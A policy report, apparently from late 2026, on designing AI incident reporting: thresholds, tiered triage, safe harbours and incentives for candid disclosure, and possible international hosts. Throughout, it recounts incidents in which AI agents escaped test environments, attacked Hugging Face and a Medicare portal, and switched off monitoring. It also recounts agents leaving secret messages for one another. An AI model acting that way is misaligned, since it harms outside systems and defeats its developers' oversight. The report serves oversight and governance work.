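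Schwab and colleagues also found that most reporting duties rely on channels built for other purposes and apply to companies that use AI rather than those that build it. A bank might have to tell its regulator that an AI system failed, while the developer who could explain the failure would not have to tell anyone. An international body could not rely on reports from national authorities, because most do not receive the reports it would need.

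In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Zhang and Kodama (2025) recommend that Chinese regulators require developers to evaluate their models for catastrophic risks and maintain written safety policies. These requirements would fit the prevention and monitoring phases of China's existing emergency system. Regulators could then learn about a dangerous capability without waiting for an incident, but they would still need reports to learn how agents behave in use.

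### A flood of reports or a missed precursor

If near misses count, the number of reports could be very large. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or thousands of agents may have escaped from tests over the summer. The California expert group warned that governments might lack the staff to monitor reports and that "adverse events" are hard to define.

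*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes one of the lowest thresholds. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the model is safe. Any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would report it within 24 hours. If the case claimed that agents cannot leave the test environment, the failed attempt on 8 May might not count, but the agents' success later that month would. However, a developer could write vague claims that few events would contradict. The case would also come too late for a model that causes an incident before its release.

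Apollo Research, which made the proposal, compares the choice to cybersecurity. A company that defines an incident too narrowly misses attacks, while too wide a definition wastes its security team's time. If the definition is complicated, staff spend time deciding whether an event qualifies while the attack continues.

An invented example gives a sense of the work involved. Suppose developers together have 1,000 control incidents and near misses a month. Ten are precursors, meaning they reveal a fault that will later cause serious harm. Twenty of the 1,000 do damage, including one of the precursors. An analyst works 150 hours a month and needs two hours to study a report. In the last row, analysts first spend ten minutes on each report, then choose 100 for full study, including eight of the ten precursors.

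| Rule | Reports a month | Analysts needed | Precursors studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only events that do damage | 20 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Report everything, study everything | 1,000 | 13.3 | 10 |
| Report everything, sort first | 1,000 | 2.4 | 8 |

Even an office that receives more reports than it can study may do better with the low threshold. Two analysts who picked reports at random would study 150 a month and find an average of 1.5 precursors, compared with one under the strict rule. This assumes that most precursors do no damage. The events of 2026 give that assumption some support, since neither the agents' activity at OpenAI in May nor the first visa form hurt anyone.

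The more serious danger of receiving too many reports is that an urgent one waits behind hundreds of trivial ones. Software could help sort them, as it already does inside the companies. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during tests because there is too much data for people to read. The American agencies warn against relying only on AI for this, and a reporting office should be equally careful, especially if it uses a model from a company whose reports it is sorting.

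### Sorting reports into tiers

Gomez and colleagues have published criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. Each incident passes through a flow chart and ends as "escalate" (countries must coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer support) or "discard" (no international action). The eight criteria ask:

1. Did AI contribute to the event?
2. Is the event outside the system's scope, as military uses may be?
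3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone extract its weights, or did its developer lose control? If so, escalate at once, whether or not there is harm.
4. Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Has harm occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing the event require several countries?
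7. Could irreversible damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

The attack on Hugging Face would probably go straight to "escalate" under the third criterion, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. The visa forms case would most likely lead to an alert under the eighth, since other companies' agents might also turn to a real website when a practice copy fails. Such an alert in May could have helped every developer that trains agents on copies of web pages.

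Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents and variations on them. Five ended as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The results were sensible for individually severe events with a clear AI cause. But the criteria led them to discard an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which they classed as a near miss, and to give only an alert for an agent that pursued its own strategy against its instructions. A body concerned about misuse and misalignment would want both cases ranked higher. Gomez and colleagues also wrote the criteria themselves and tested them only on paper, so officials working under pressure might reach different answers.

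The fourth criterion corrects a fault in existing law, which assesses incidents one at a time. Gomez and colleagues cite the non-consensual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. One image might not count as a serious incident, but together they clearly do. The EU already requires banks and other financial firms to assess computer failures with the same root cause together. Its rules also use several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses, whereas SB 53 relies on 50 casualties or $1 billion.

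Some harms do not occur as separate events. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Requiring a report for every such conversation would generate reports continuously, but excluding them all would miss a large harm. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal range and requiring a report when the rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. Companies would first have to agree on what to count.

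Combining these ideas, an international body could ask for three kinds of report:

| Kind of event | Examples | What the developer sends |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | An agent breaks into an outside system or disables its monitoring; someone steals model weights | A short notice within 24 hours, with details later |
| Near miss or minor incident | A safeguard stops an agent from reaching the internet; an agent submits a practice form to a real website | A monthly list, grouped by cause |
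| Continuing harm | Signs of emotional dependence among users; routine scams | Rates every three months, and a notice if they change sharply |

Whatever the tier, the developer should tell affected outsiders at once. Less urgent reports could go through a channel California already has. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Adding a list of near misses would take them little extra work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the state's decisions on how to sort what it receives will shape its approach for years, and New York and Illinois may well follow those decisions.

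### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026 GovAI, a research organisation, published seven recommendations by Zaheed Kara for closing the gaps in American state law and the EU regime. There is a practical objection to each.

| Recommendation | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Authorities may receive more than they can read |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Tests meant to provoke misbehaviour would fill the register |
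| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Few people are qualified, and developers would have to open their systems |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it | Tracing can expose users and may fail for models run privately |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Stored transcripts are costly, private and attractive to thieves |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Careless companies might escape punishment |
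| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | A published lesson may reveal a weakness that others have not yet repaired |

Tiers deal with much of the objection to near misses. A fairly simple rule could also deal with the objection about tests. It would exclude whatever a test was designed to provoke, as long as it stays inside the test, and include anything that gets out or interferes with monitoring. The rule would cover an agent that hacks Hugging Face or leaves secret messages for other agents, but not one that hacks a practice server.

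Preserving data probably offers the most benefit for the burden it imposes. Anthropic and OpenAI found several of the 2026 incidents only because they had kept old records, and investigators cannot recover what a company has deleted. Lawmakers could start with the records of developers' own tests, where most of these incidents began. Privacy is a real concern with customers' conversations, but much less so with these test records.

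Independent investigation is harder to provide. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a small group of little-known research organisations, and OpenAI's investigators agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. But the visit took three researchers only six days, so a modest permanent team could have examined each known incident in the same depth. If there were really thousands of escapes, the team would have needed to choose which to investigate, using the common severity score that the American agencies have yet to write.

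## Getting AI developers to report candidly

Whatever the threshold and the deadline, a developer's own staff are usually the first to decide whether an event qualifies, and outsiders can seldom check their decision. A company that expects to suffer for an honest report can delay it, describe the event vaguely or avoid looking for such events. Designers of a reporting system therefore have to consider the consequences a company faces for reporting candidly.

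### What a company risks by reporting

A disclosure can quickly lead to a lawsuit. In November 2025 OpenAI and Mixpanel, a data analytics firm OpenAI used, disclosed that hackers had obtained names, email addresses and similar details of thousands of users. A Californian filed a class action against both companies on 1 December, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) reports.

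Enforcement can follow just as fast. On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a coalition of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to the company about the attack. Their letter took many of its facts from Hugging Face's technical report. They told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop the tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena.

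Developers also worry about trade secrets, because explaining why an agent misbehaved may mean describing how the company trains its models. When California required developers to reveal their training data, the AI company xAI sued to block the law. It argued that such datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

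A report can also help attackers if it describes a weakness that others have not yet repaired. Security researchers usually tell the software's maker first and publish later. Google's Project Zero team, for example, normally gives a maker 90 days before publishing. The same practice would suit a flaw in a test environment, but it would work less well for a behavior that a model learned in training, which may take longer to remove.

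The harm to a company's reputation is partly unfair, because the company that searches its records most thoroughly will find the most incidents, while a rival that never looks can truthfully say it knows of none.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that its testing is a public nuisance. A court has yet to rule on these allegations.

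Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. Bonta writes that the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also cites two OpenAI publications from the autumn (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In one, the company reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. In the other, it found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The complaint's figures for how many agents took part match those of the researchers OpenAI had invited to investigate.

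Bonta also uses OpenAI's own promises against it. The company's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks, calls for continuous monitoring, which OpenAI allegedly failed to carry out (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). Prosecutors can easily use published statements as evidence. When the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, the state based its allegations about the company's public statements on personal knowledge and made all its other allegations only "upon information and belief".

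But California's case also concerns what OpenAI did not disclose. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also accuses it of obstructing the investigation. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the complaint, which says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages.

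OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack.

The legal claims in this case concern how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public about its safeguards, so the suit does not penalise disclosure itself. But without OpenAI's admissions and reports, Bonta would have had far less to put in the complaint. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise a developer to avoid a similar suit either by being fully open or by publishing and promising less. California's SB 53 limits the second option by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, but the framework can be vague.

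The size of the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 would cost the defendants only $400,000 in total. But courts can count misleading messages instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. The state also wants a court to make OpenAI give up profits and change its business, which could cost the company more than the fines.

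### When silence is cheaper

A purely self-interested company might save money by hiding an incident, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer discovers an incident that nobody outside has noticed. Reporting it would cost 20 in legal liability and 5 in reputation, for a total of 25. If the company stays silent and someone finds out, it loses the same 20 in liability, plus a fine of 10 for concealment and 15 in lost trust, for a total of 45. With a 30% chance of discovery, silence costs 0.3 × 45 = 13.5 on average, compared with 25 for reporting.

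In general, reporting is cheaper when

(1 − s) × L + R < p × (L + F + T)

Here L is the liability, s is the share of it that a safe harbour waives, R is the damage to reputation from reporting, p is the chance of discovery, F is the fine for concealment and T is the trust lost if the concealment is discovered. The table changes one or two of these at a time.

| Change | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
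|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 13.5 | Silence |
| Safe harbour waives 80% of liability | 9 | 13.5 | Reporting |
| Chance of discovery doubles to 60% | 25 | 27 | Reporting |
| Safe harbour waives 50% of liability | 15 | 13.5 | Silence |
| Chance of discovery rises to 40% | 25 | 18 | Silence |
| Safe harbour waives 50% and chance of discovery rises to 40% | 15 | 18 | Reporting |
| Fine rises from 10 to 50 | 25 | 25.5 | Reporting |

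A generous safe harbour or a doubled chance of discovery is enough by itself to get developers to report candidly. A smaller safe harbour and a smaller increase in the chance of discovery work only together, but combining them may be easier politically than a large change to either. Raising fines is the least efficient of the three measures, because at a 30% chance of discovery the government has to multiply the fine by almost five.

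The result is different for a near miss. Suppose that reporting one would bring the company only 2 in liability, because nobody was hurt, but still 5 in reputational damage, and that outsiders have only a 5% chance of discovering it. The company would then lose 7 by reporting, but would expect to lose only 0.05 × (2 + 10 + 15) = 1.35 by staying silent. A safe harbour that waived 80% of the liability would reduce the loss from reporting only to 5.4. If the report were also confidential, and the reputational damage fell to 0.5, the loss would be 0.9 and the company would report. A system designed for near misses therefore needs confidentiality at least as much as immunity.

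In the model, candour does not reduce liability, but evidence from hospitals suggests that it can. In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) found that new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month for every 100,000 patient visits and other contacts after the full programme was in place. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole decline. Still, the hospitals did not face the surge in lawsuits that many lawyers would have expected.

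### Lowering the cost of a report

A safe harbour can protect a company from penalties for what happened, or it can merely stop others from using the report against it. A 2022 American law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure provides the second kind. Courts may not admit a company's report as evidence, nor any document the company wrote solely to prepare it. Victims can still sue over the attack itself if they have other evidence. If a company fails to report, the cybersecurity agency CISA can subpoena the information and pass it to prosecutors.

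This difference gives companies a reason to report early. Under a similar rule for AI, if OpenAI had reported each loss of control when it found it, California could not have quoted those reports in court. If OpenAI had waited for investigators to ask, its answers would not have had that protection.

Competition law goes further and waives penalties. The US Justice Department grants immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses. After the department made the immunity more certain in 1993, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The offer works because each member fears that another will confess first. Most AI incidents involve no second company that could report first, but the intrusions during tests run by the firm Irregular involved several companies. Immunity for the first to report might have made them race to come forward.

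If an AI safe harbour fails, the most likely reason is that no single government can offer a complete one. NASA's reporting system for pilots could rely on a single regulator that controlled the penalty. But Alabama could issue its subpoena to OpenAI regardless of what California promised. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight new state suits and five private ones in a single October week, mostly about other harms. An Australian agency whose website an AI agent had entered could also sue in Australia. An international body cannot waive any of these claims, so its members would have to write the protection into their own laws.

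Confidentiality is easier to offer, since the recipient only has to keep the reports private. American hospitals share records of errors with patient safety organisations under a 2005 law that keeps the records out of court. The law's limits have long been disputed. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that patients could obtain error reports that state law required hospitals to keep, even if the hospitals had also sent them to a patient safety organisation. An AI developer would likewise have to ask whether a record that one government requires it to keep loses its protection in another country.

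Removing names from incident reports protects an AI developer less than a pilot, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies that train frontier models. Anyone who reads the news would know which company had reported several hundred agents attacking a site that hosts AI models. To protect developers, the recipient may have to delay publication or combine several incidents into one lesson.

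Promises of confidentiality are more believable when the recipient of reports is separate from the regulator, as NASA was for pilots. California's system only partly follows that model. The emergency office that receives the reports may share them with other agencies, and the attorney general enforces SB 53, so a company's lawyer would have to assume that anything the company sends could reach a prosecutor. But if the recipient is completely separate, an analyst who learns of a dangerous practice may have no power to stop it. The recipient therefore needs a narrow exception to confidentiality for continuing danger, and people should know about it before they report.

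An early proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, argued that AI developers should share safety-critical information with governments, other companies and independent experts, either voluntarily or under regulation. These recipients need different details. A competitor can fix its own test environment without knowing whose failed, but a government deciding whether to intervene needs to know which developer was involved.

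### Making silence riskier

Regulators can fine a company for concealing an incident, separately from any penalty for the incident itself. In October 2023, another driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, which Cruise left out of its first reports to the federal safety regulator. Cruise later paid the regulator $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000. The loss of trust hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. California suspended its driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the business, gave up on robotaxis at the end of 2024.

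SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. Personal liability could have more effect. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of hiding a data breach from federal investigators. But if penalties for lateness are harsh, a developer that finds an incident in old records after the deadline may decide that it is safer never to report it. A lower penalty for reports that are late but voluntary would avoid this, and the deadline should run from discovery, as California's does.

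Whistleblower protection makes incidents more likely to be discovered, because staff can report what their employer does not. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also forbids retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that the company has broken the law. An engineer who noticed OpenAI's agents leaving one another messages in May might not have qualified. The rule also does not cover staff at outside testing firms. The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August asked for broader protection, covering employees who report harmful conduct.

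Many employees also own shares in their company, so a damaging report can cost them a lot of money even if they keep their jobs. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity if they criticised the company. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report securities violations 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. A reward based on fines would do little to encourage reports of AI near misses, which may not lead to fines. A fixed payment for a useful report might work better, though it could also attract weak claims.

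Required logs make problems more likely to be discovered without relying on anyone's courage to report them. Since December 2017, most American long-distance lorry drivers have had to record their driving hours with electronic devices instead of paper logs, which were easy to falsify. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) found that drivers then broke the limits on hours much less often, but that accidents did not measurably fall. Drivers for small companies were also caught speeding more often, perhaps because they were trying to cover the same distance in less time. The lesson for AI is that a log improves whatever it measures, and that developers may respond in ways regulators did not intend.

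Unless the law requires developers to keep records, the threat of lawsuits encourages them to keep fewer. Developers found several 2026 incidents in old transcripts, which may now become evidence in lawsuits. If a law requires every developer to keep such transcripts, none gains an advantage by deleting them.

Outside audits can find incidents that a company has overlooked or hidden, but their accuracy depends heavily on who hires the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked part of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI developers mostly choose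 their own investigators, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. A reporting body could instead collect fees from all developers and assign the auditors. But it would need enough qualified auditors, and some of the best have worked for the companies they would examine.

Victims and users are another source of information that companies cannot control. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), by Dixon and Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from the public. As with disease outbreaks, even poor reports from outsiders could give a developer a reason to report an incident first.

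### Offering developers something in return

Nuclear power shows what companies can gain from one another's near misses. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and shut off emergency cooling water. They recovered in time, partly because the reactor was running at low power. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose operators had not heard about Davis-Besse. American nuclear companies knew that another accident at any plant could ruin them all, so they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and circulates lessons among its members.

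Leading AI companies have formally agreed to a similar arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced in March 2025 that all its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. So the three developers whose agents entered outside systems in 2026 had already agreed to exchange some kinds of warning. Because the exchange is private, outsiders cannot tell how much the members shared or whether it prevented anything. The agreement's categories were also written mainly for attacks and dangerous abilities, and do not clearly cover an agent that misbehaves in a test.

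The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would let organisations confidentially report AI security incidents, agent misbehaviour and near misses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The alliance would analyse the reports and notify the parties concerned. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened a draft for public comment on 4 August. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting.

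That list includes a victim of the July attack, but none of the three companies whose agents caused the incidents of 2026. *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) had already noted absences when the alliance began. SAFE could still learn a lot from companies that use agents or are harmed by them, but it would need the developers' records to explain why an agent misbehaved.

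In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, objects that the draft treats governments as "non-controlling observers" and gives no role to an international public institution, so the founding companies would define what counts as an incident. Accascina compares this with the body that manages internet names, which the United States handed to private leadership in 1998. The dispute over that body's legitimacy lasted until 2016. Accascina wants public institutions to help design the categories and distribute the lessons, without governments reading confidential reports or vetoing decisions.

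In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores asks what SAFE could offer developers, since pilots report in exchange for immunity and a private alliance cannot grant it. Accascina replies that SAFE would at least provide a common record. Flores's own example shows why that would be useful. The Chinese company Alibaba was training an agent called ROME when a cloud firewall detected that it had escaped its limits. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem. It later described the incident in a small part of a technical paper, and according to Flores the media did not notice for months. Alibaba had disclosed the incident, but without a shared register, hardly anyone who could have used the warning saw it.

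The body can reward reporting by sharing lessons only with organisations that report. In the calculation above, membership would have to be worth more than 11.5 for a developer to be better off reporting than staying silent, without any other change. That is a lot for a leading developer that already has its own researchers, but access to lessons might be enough to persuade a bank or a small company. Sharing only with members would leave everyone else exposed, including people who run downloadable models. A reasonable compromise would give members the technical details early and everyone a plain warning.

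Insurance can give AI developers a financial reason to report. Many liability policies already let a customer notify the insurer of an event that may lead to a claim. The policy in force when the customer gives notice then covers the claim, even if it arrives years later, and a company that does not give notice can lose its cover. An insurer could extend this to near misses with AI agents, or charge a lower premium to companies that keep logs and report to an independent body. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer, for example, requires membership of the operators' institute, whose inspection ratings can affect a plant's premium.

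This depends on insurers wanting the business. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have had standard wording available for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. The largest developers can also carry much of the risk themselves, so a discount may hardly affect them. And if reporting a near miss raises next year's premium, insurance gives developers another reason not to report. An insurer would have to promise not to raise premiums over reported near misses, and to share what it learns, including with its competitors.

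### Does immunity reward negligence?

The main objection to safe harbours is that a company could neglect safety, cause an accident, report it and escape the consequences, while the victims never learn what happened. Flores thinks it would be hard to persuade lawmakers and voters to accept safe harbours after a summer of containment failures. Their doubts would be reasonable, because the threat of liability also encourages developers to prevent incidents. A developer that expects to pay for only a fifth of the damage has less reason to spend money on a secure test environment.

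The usual reply is that a safe harbour can exclude crimes, deliberate harm and gross negligence, as aviation's protections broadly do. But a company that cannot predict whether a court will call its conduct gross negligence may not trust the protection. Simpler exclusions would be easier to predict. For instance, the law could deny protection for a second incident with the same cause within a year. Under that rule, OpenAI could have reported its agents' first unauthorised internet access in May 2026 without penalty, but it would have had no protection for the attack in July, when agents reached the internet again.

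Governments can also waive their own penalties for companies that report, while leaving victims' claims alone. Suppose that half of the liability of 20 in the earlier calculation is compensation and half is government penalties. If the government waives the penalties, reporting costs 10 + 5 = 15, still slightly more than the 13.5 for silence. Raising the chance of discovery from 30% to 35% increases the cost of silence to 15.75, so the company reports. Victims then always receive the full 10. If the company stayed silent, they would receive it only if someone discovered the incident, which averages 3 at a 30% chance of discovery.

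American competition law has a version of this compromise. Victims of a cartel can normally claim three times their losses, but since 2004 a company that confesses first and helps the victims with their case has had to pay only for the losses it caused. The victims lose the chance of a larger award from that company but gain its evidence against the other cartel members.

Time limits reduce the secrecy. The protection could lapse if the developer misses the reporting deadline, and confidentiality could end once other companies have had time to repair the weakness. For everything else, Accascina suggests a default of "reports confidential, lessons public", with exceptions that are narrow, written down, open to review and limited in time. The company concerned could correct errors and point out real dangers, but it would not decide alone what others may read, because it could easily treat embarrassment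 as a security risk.

Publishing lessons only partly answers the complaint about victims. A bulletin about an unnamed agent entering an unnamed health portal helps other website owners, but not the people whose data the portal held. The safe harbour should therefore apply only if the developer has also told the affected organisation what its agent did, which system it entered and what it took.

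## Placing the work in an international body

Reporting rules and safe harbours are national laws, so a government that adopts them will mostly hear from developers in its own country. Yet AI incidents often cross borders. When an American company's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the Australian government learned of it only because the company eventually sent an email. An international body could collect reports from many countries and warn the rest, but every extra organisation that handles a report can delay or leak it.

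### What an international level adds

Pooling reports reveals a pattern sooner. Suppose ten countries each receive an average of one report of the same fault every ten months. Each country would wait about 30 months for three reports, whereas an office that received all ten countries' reports would have three after about three months.

Some cases also make sense only when someone combines reports from two countries, because a developer can see what its agent did but a victim abroad can see only the damage. Gomez and colleagues argue for escalating a case before anyone has confirmed harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both how the risk develops and what harm results.

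Countries without a frontier developer need someone to warn them. Teo (2026), Singapore's digital minister, says in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* that such countries may come to rely on AI systems they do not control and cannot fully inspect. Teo adds that their policymakers may have little idea of how a system works when something goes wrong.

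A shared record is also harder for one government to suppress. The public learned about the fuel switches in the China Eastern crash because a second country had a copy of the flight data. An AI developer's home government may be just as reluctant to publish a failure, particularly if its army or ministries use the model.

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* also raises the danger that a government could mistake an AI failure for a deliberate attack. If an American company's AI agent had entered a Chinese ministry's computers during a test, investigators would have found a skilled intruder working from the United States. A quick message through an agreed channel would have given them another explanation, although they might not have believed it.

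### The case against

Most frontier developers are in the United States or China. If both countries ran good reporting systems and published what they learned, other countries would get much of the benefit without an international body. An international body in which neither country took part would receive reports mainly from users and victims, who seldom have the logs needed to work out why an agent misbehaved.

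Secrecy is a further obstacle. A collection of unrepaired weaknesses from 20 countries would attract every capable intelligence service, and it would be only as safe as the least careful member kept it. Governments would therefore probably withhold the most serious cases.

An international body could also duplicate work. A large American developer may already have to report to California and the EU, with New York and Illinois to follow in 2027. It also exchanges warnings with competitors through an industry group. Another form with another deadline would take time from the staff investigating the incident.

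Finally, an international office could slow down the people who most need to act quickly, for instance if a developer waited for the office's approval before contacting the victim.

These are good arguments against a large agency with its own reporting rules. They are weaker against a small office that receives copies of reports companies have already written for national authorities, and records the cause of a failure but not the technical details of how to exploit it.

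### What governments have agreed and what they have only suggested

By early December 2026, many governments had endorsed the idea of sharing incident reports, but none of the main texts created a place to send them.

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | What it offers on incidents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Leaders' call for control of frontier AI | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Signed, without a system to carry it out |
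| 28 October | Singapore's pilot | Voluntary exchange of incidents and near misses, including users' reports | Suggested; expert talks to follow |
| 9 November | Paris declaration | Early warning and timely sharing of control incidents | Signed, but governments will only explore a mechanism |
| 30 November | Britain's Manchester Compact | Incident reporting | Planned for 2027 |
| Undated | US–China reporting system | Reports within 48 hours | Suggested in a policy paper |

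Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), but none from the United States or China did. The call asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. Receiving incident reports is not among those functions, so governments would have to add it.

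Singapore's proposal is more practical because participants would test a secure way to exchange reports before considering anything larger. The exchange would respect security and commercial secrets. AsiaOne reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested that small groups of countries from different regions lead separate workstreams, building on existing efforts. According to EconoTimes, Finland and Norway promised expert-level talks among interested countries but set no timetable.

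The most useful part of Wong's plan is its use of reports from governments and businesses that use AI. Singapore and its partners could start collecting these reports without permission from Washington, Beijing or any developer. A bank in Singapore and a hospital in Norway may have seen the same agent ignore a limit, even if neither can explain why.

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information on control incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". That wording could cover the agents' activity inside OpenAI in May, which no existing law clearly covered. But the signatories don't commit to creating a new body. They promise only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

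The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and is open to others. The Dutch government's copy adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, but Google, which confirmed its Gemini case only after a newspaper reported it, did not. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) notes that Meta, China and the United States did not sign either, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. That complaint is fair on incidents, because the text sets no deadline for reporting them and does not say who should receive the reports.

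Britain hopes to go further through its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The compact starts from the principle, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so it is one of the few forums where they could accept the same text. But the G20 works by consensus and has no permanent staff to run a reporting system.

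On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to create a global AI safety framework within a year, according to Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so a successor will have to pursue the framework.

The US–China paper proposes the most specific thresholds. Each government would report an AI incident that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost over $200,000, or seriously disrupted critical infrastructure for more than an hour. The report would describe the model, the failure, its effects, whether the developer had contained it and what would happen next. Reporting would be voluntary and confidential, and a working group of developers from both countries would review the reports.

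These thresholds are far lower than California's, but they still depend on harm. Neither OpenAI's early signals nor Claude's false police tip would have met them. The plan also relies on national contact points, which are useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea is a more encouraging precedent. Under it, their navies met regularly to review dangerous encounters. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) quotes a Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, who similarly called for channels that stay open "even when competition is intense" at a forum on business with China.

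### Four possible hosts

The body that receives the reports could be the UN panel, the OECD, the network of national AI safety institutes or a new agency.

| Host | Access to evidence | Trust | Speed | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Mostly published research and what companies choose to share | Wide, but the US opposes it | Two months for its September brief | Answers to all 193 UN members |
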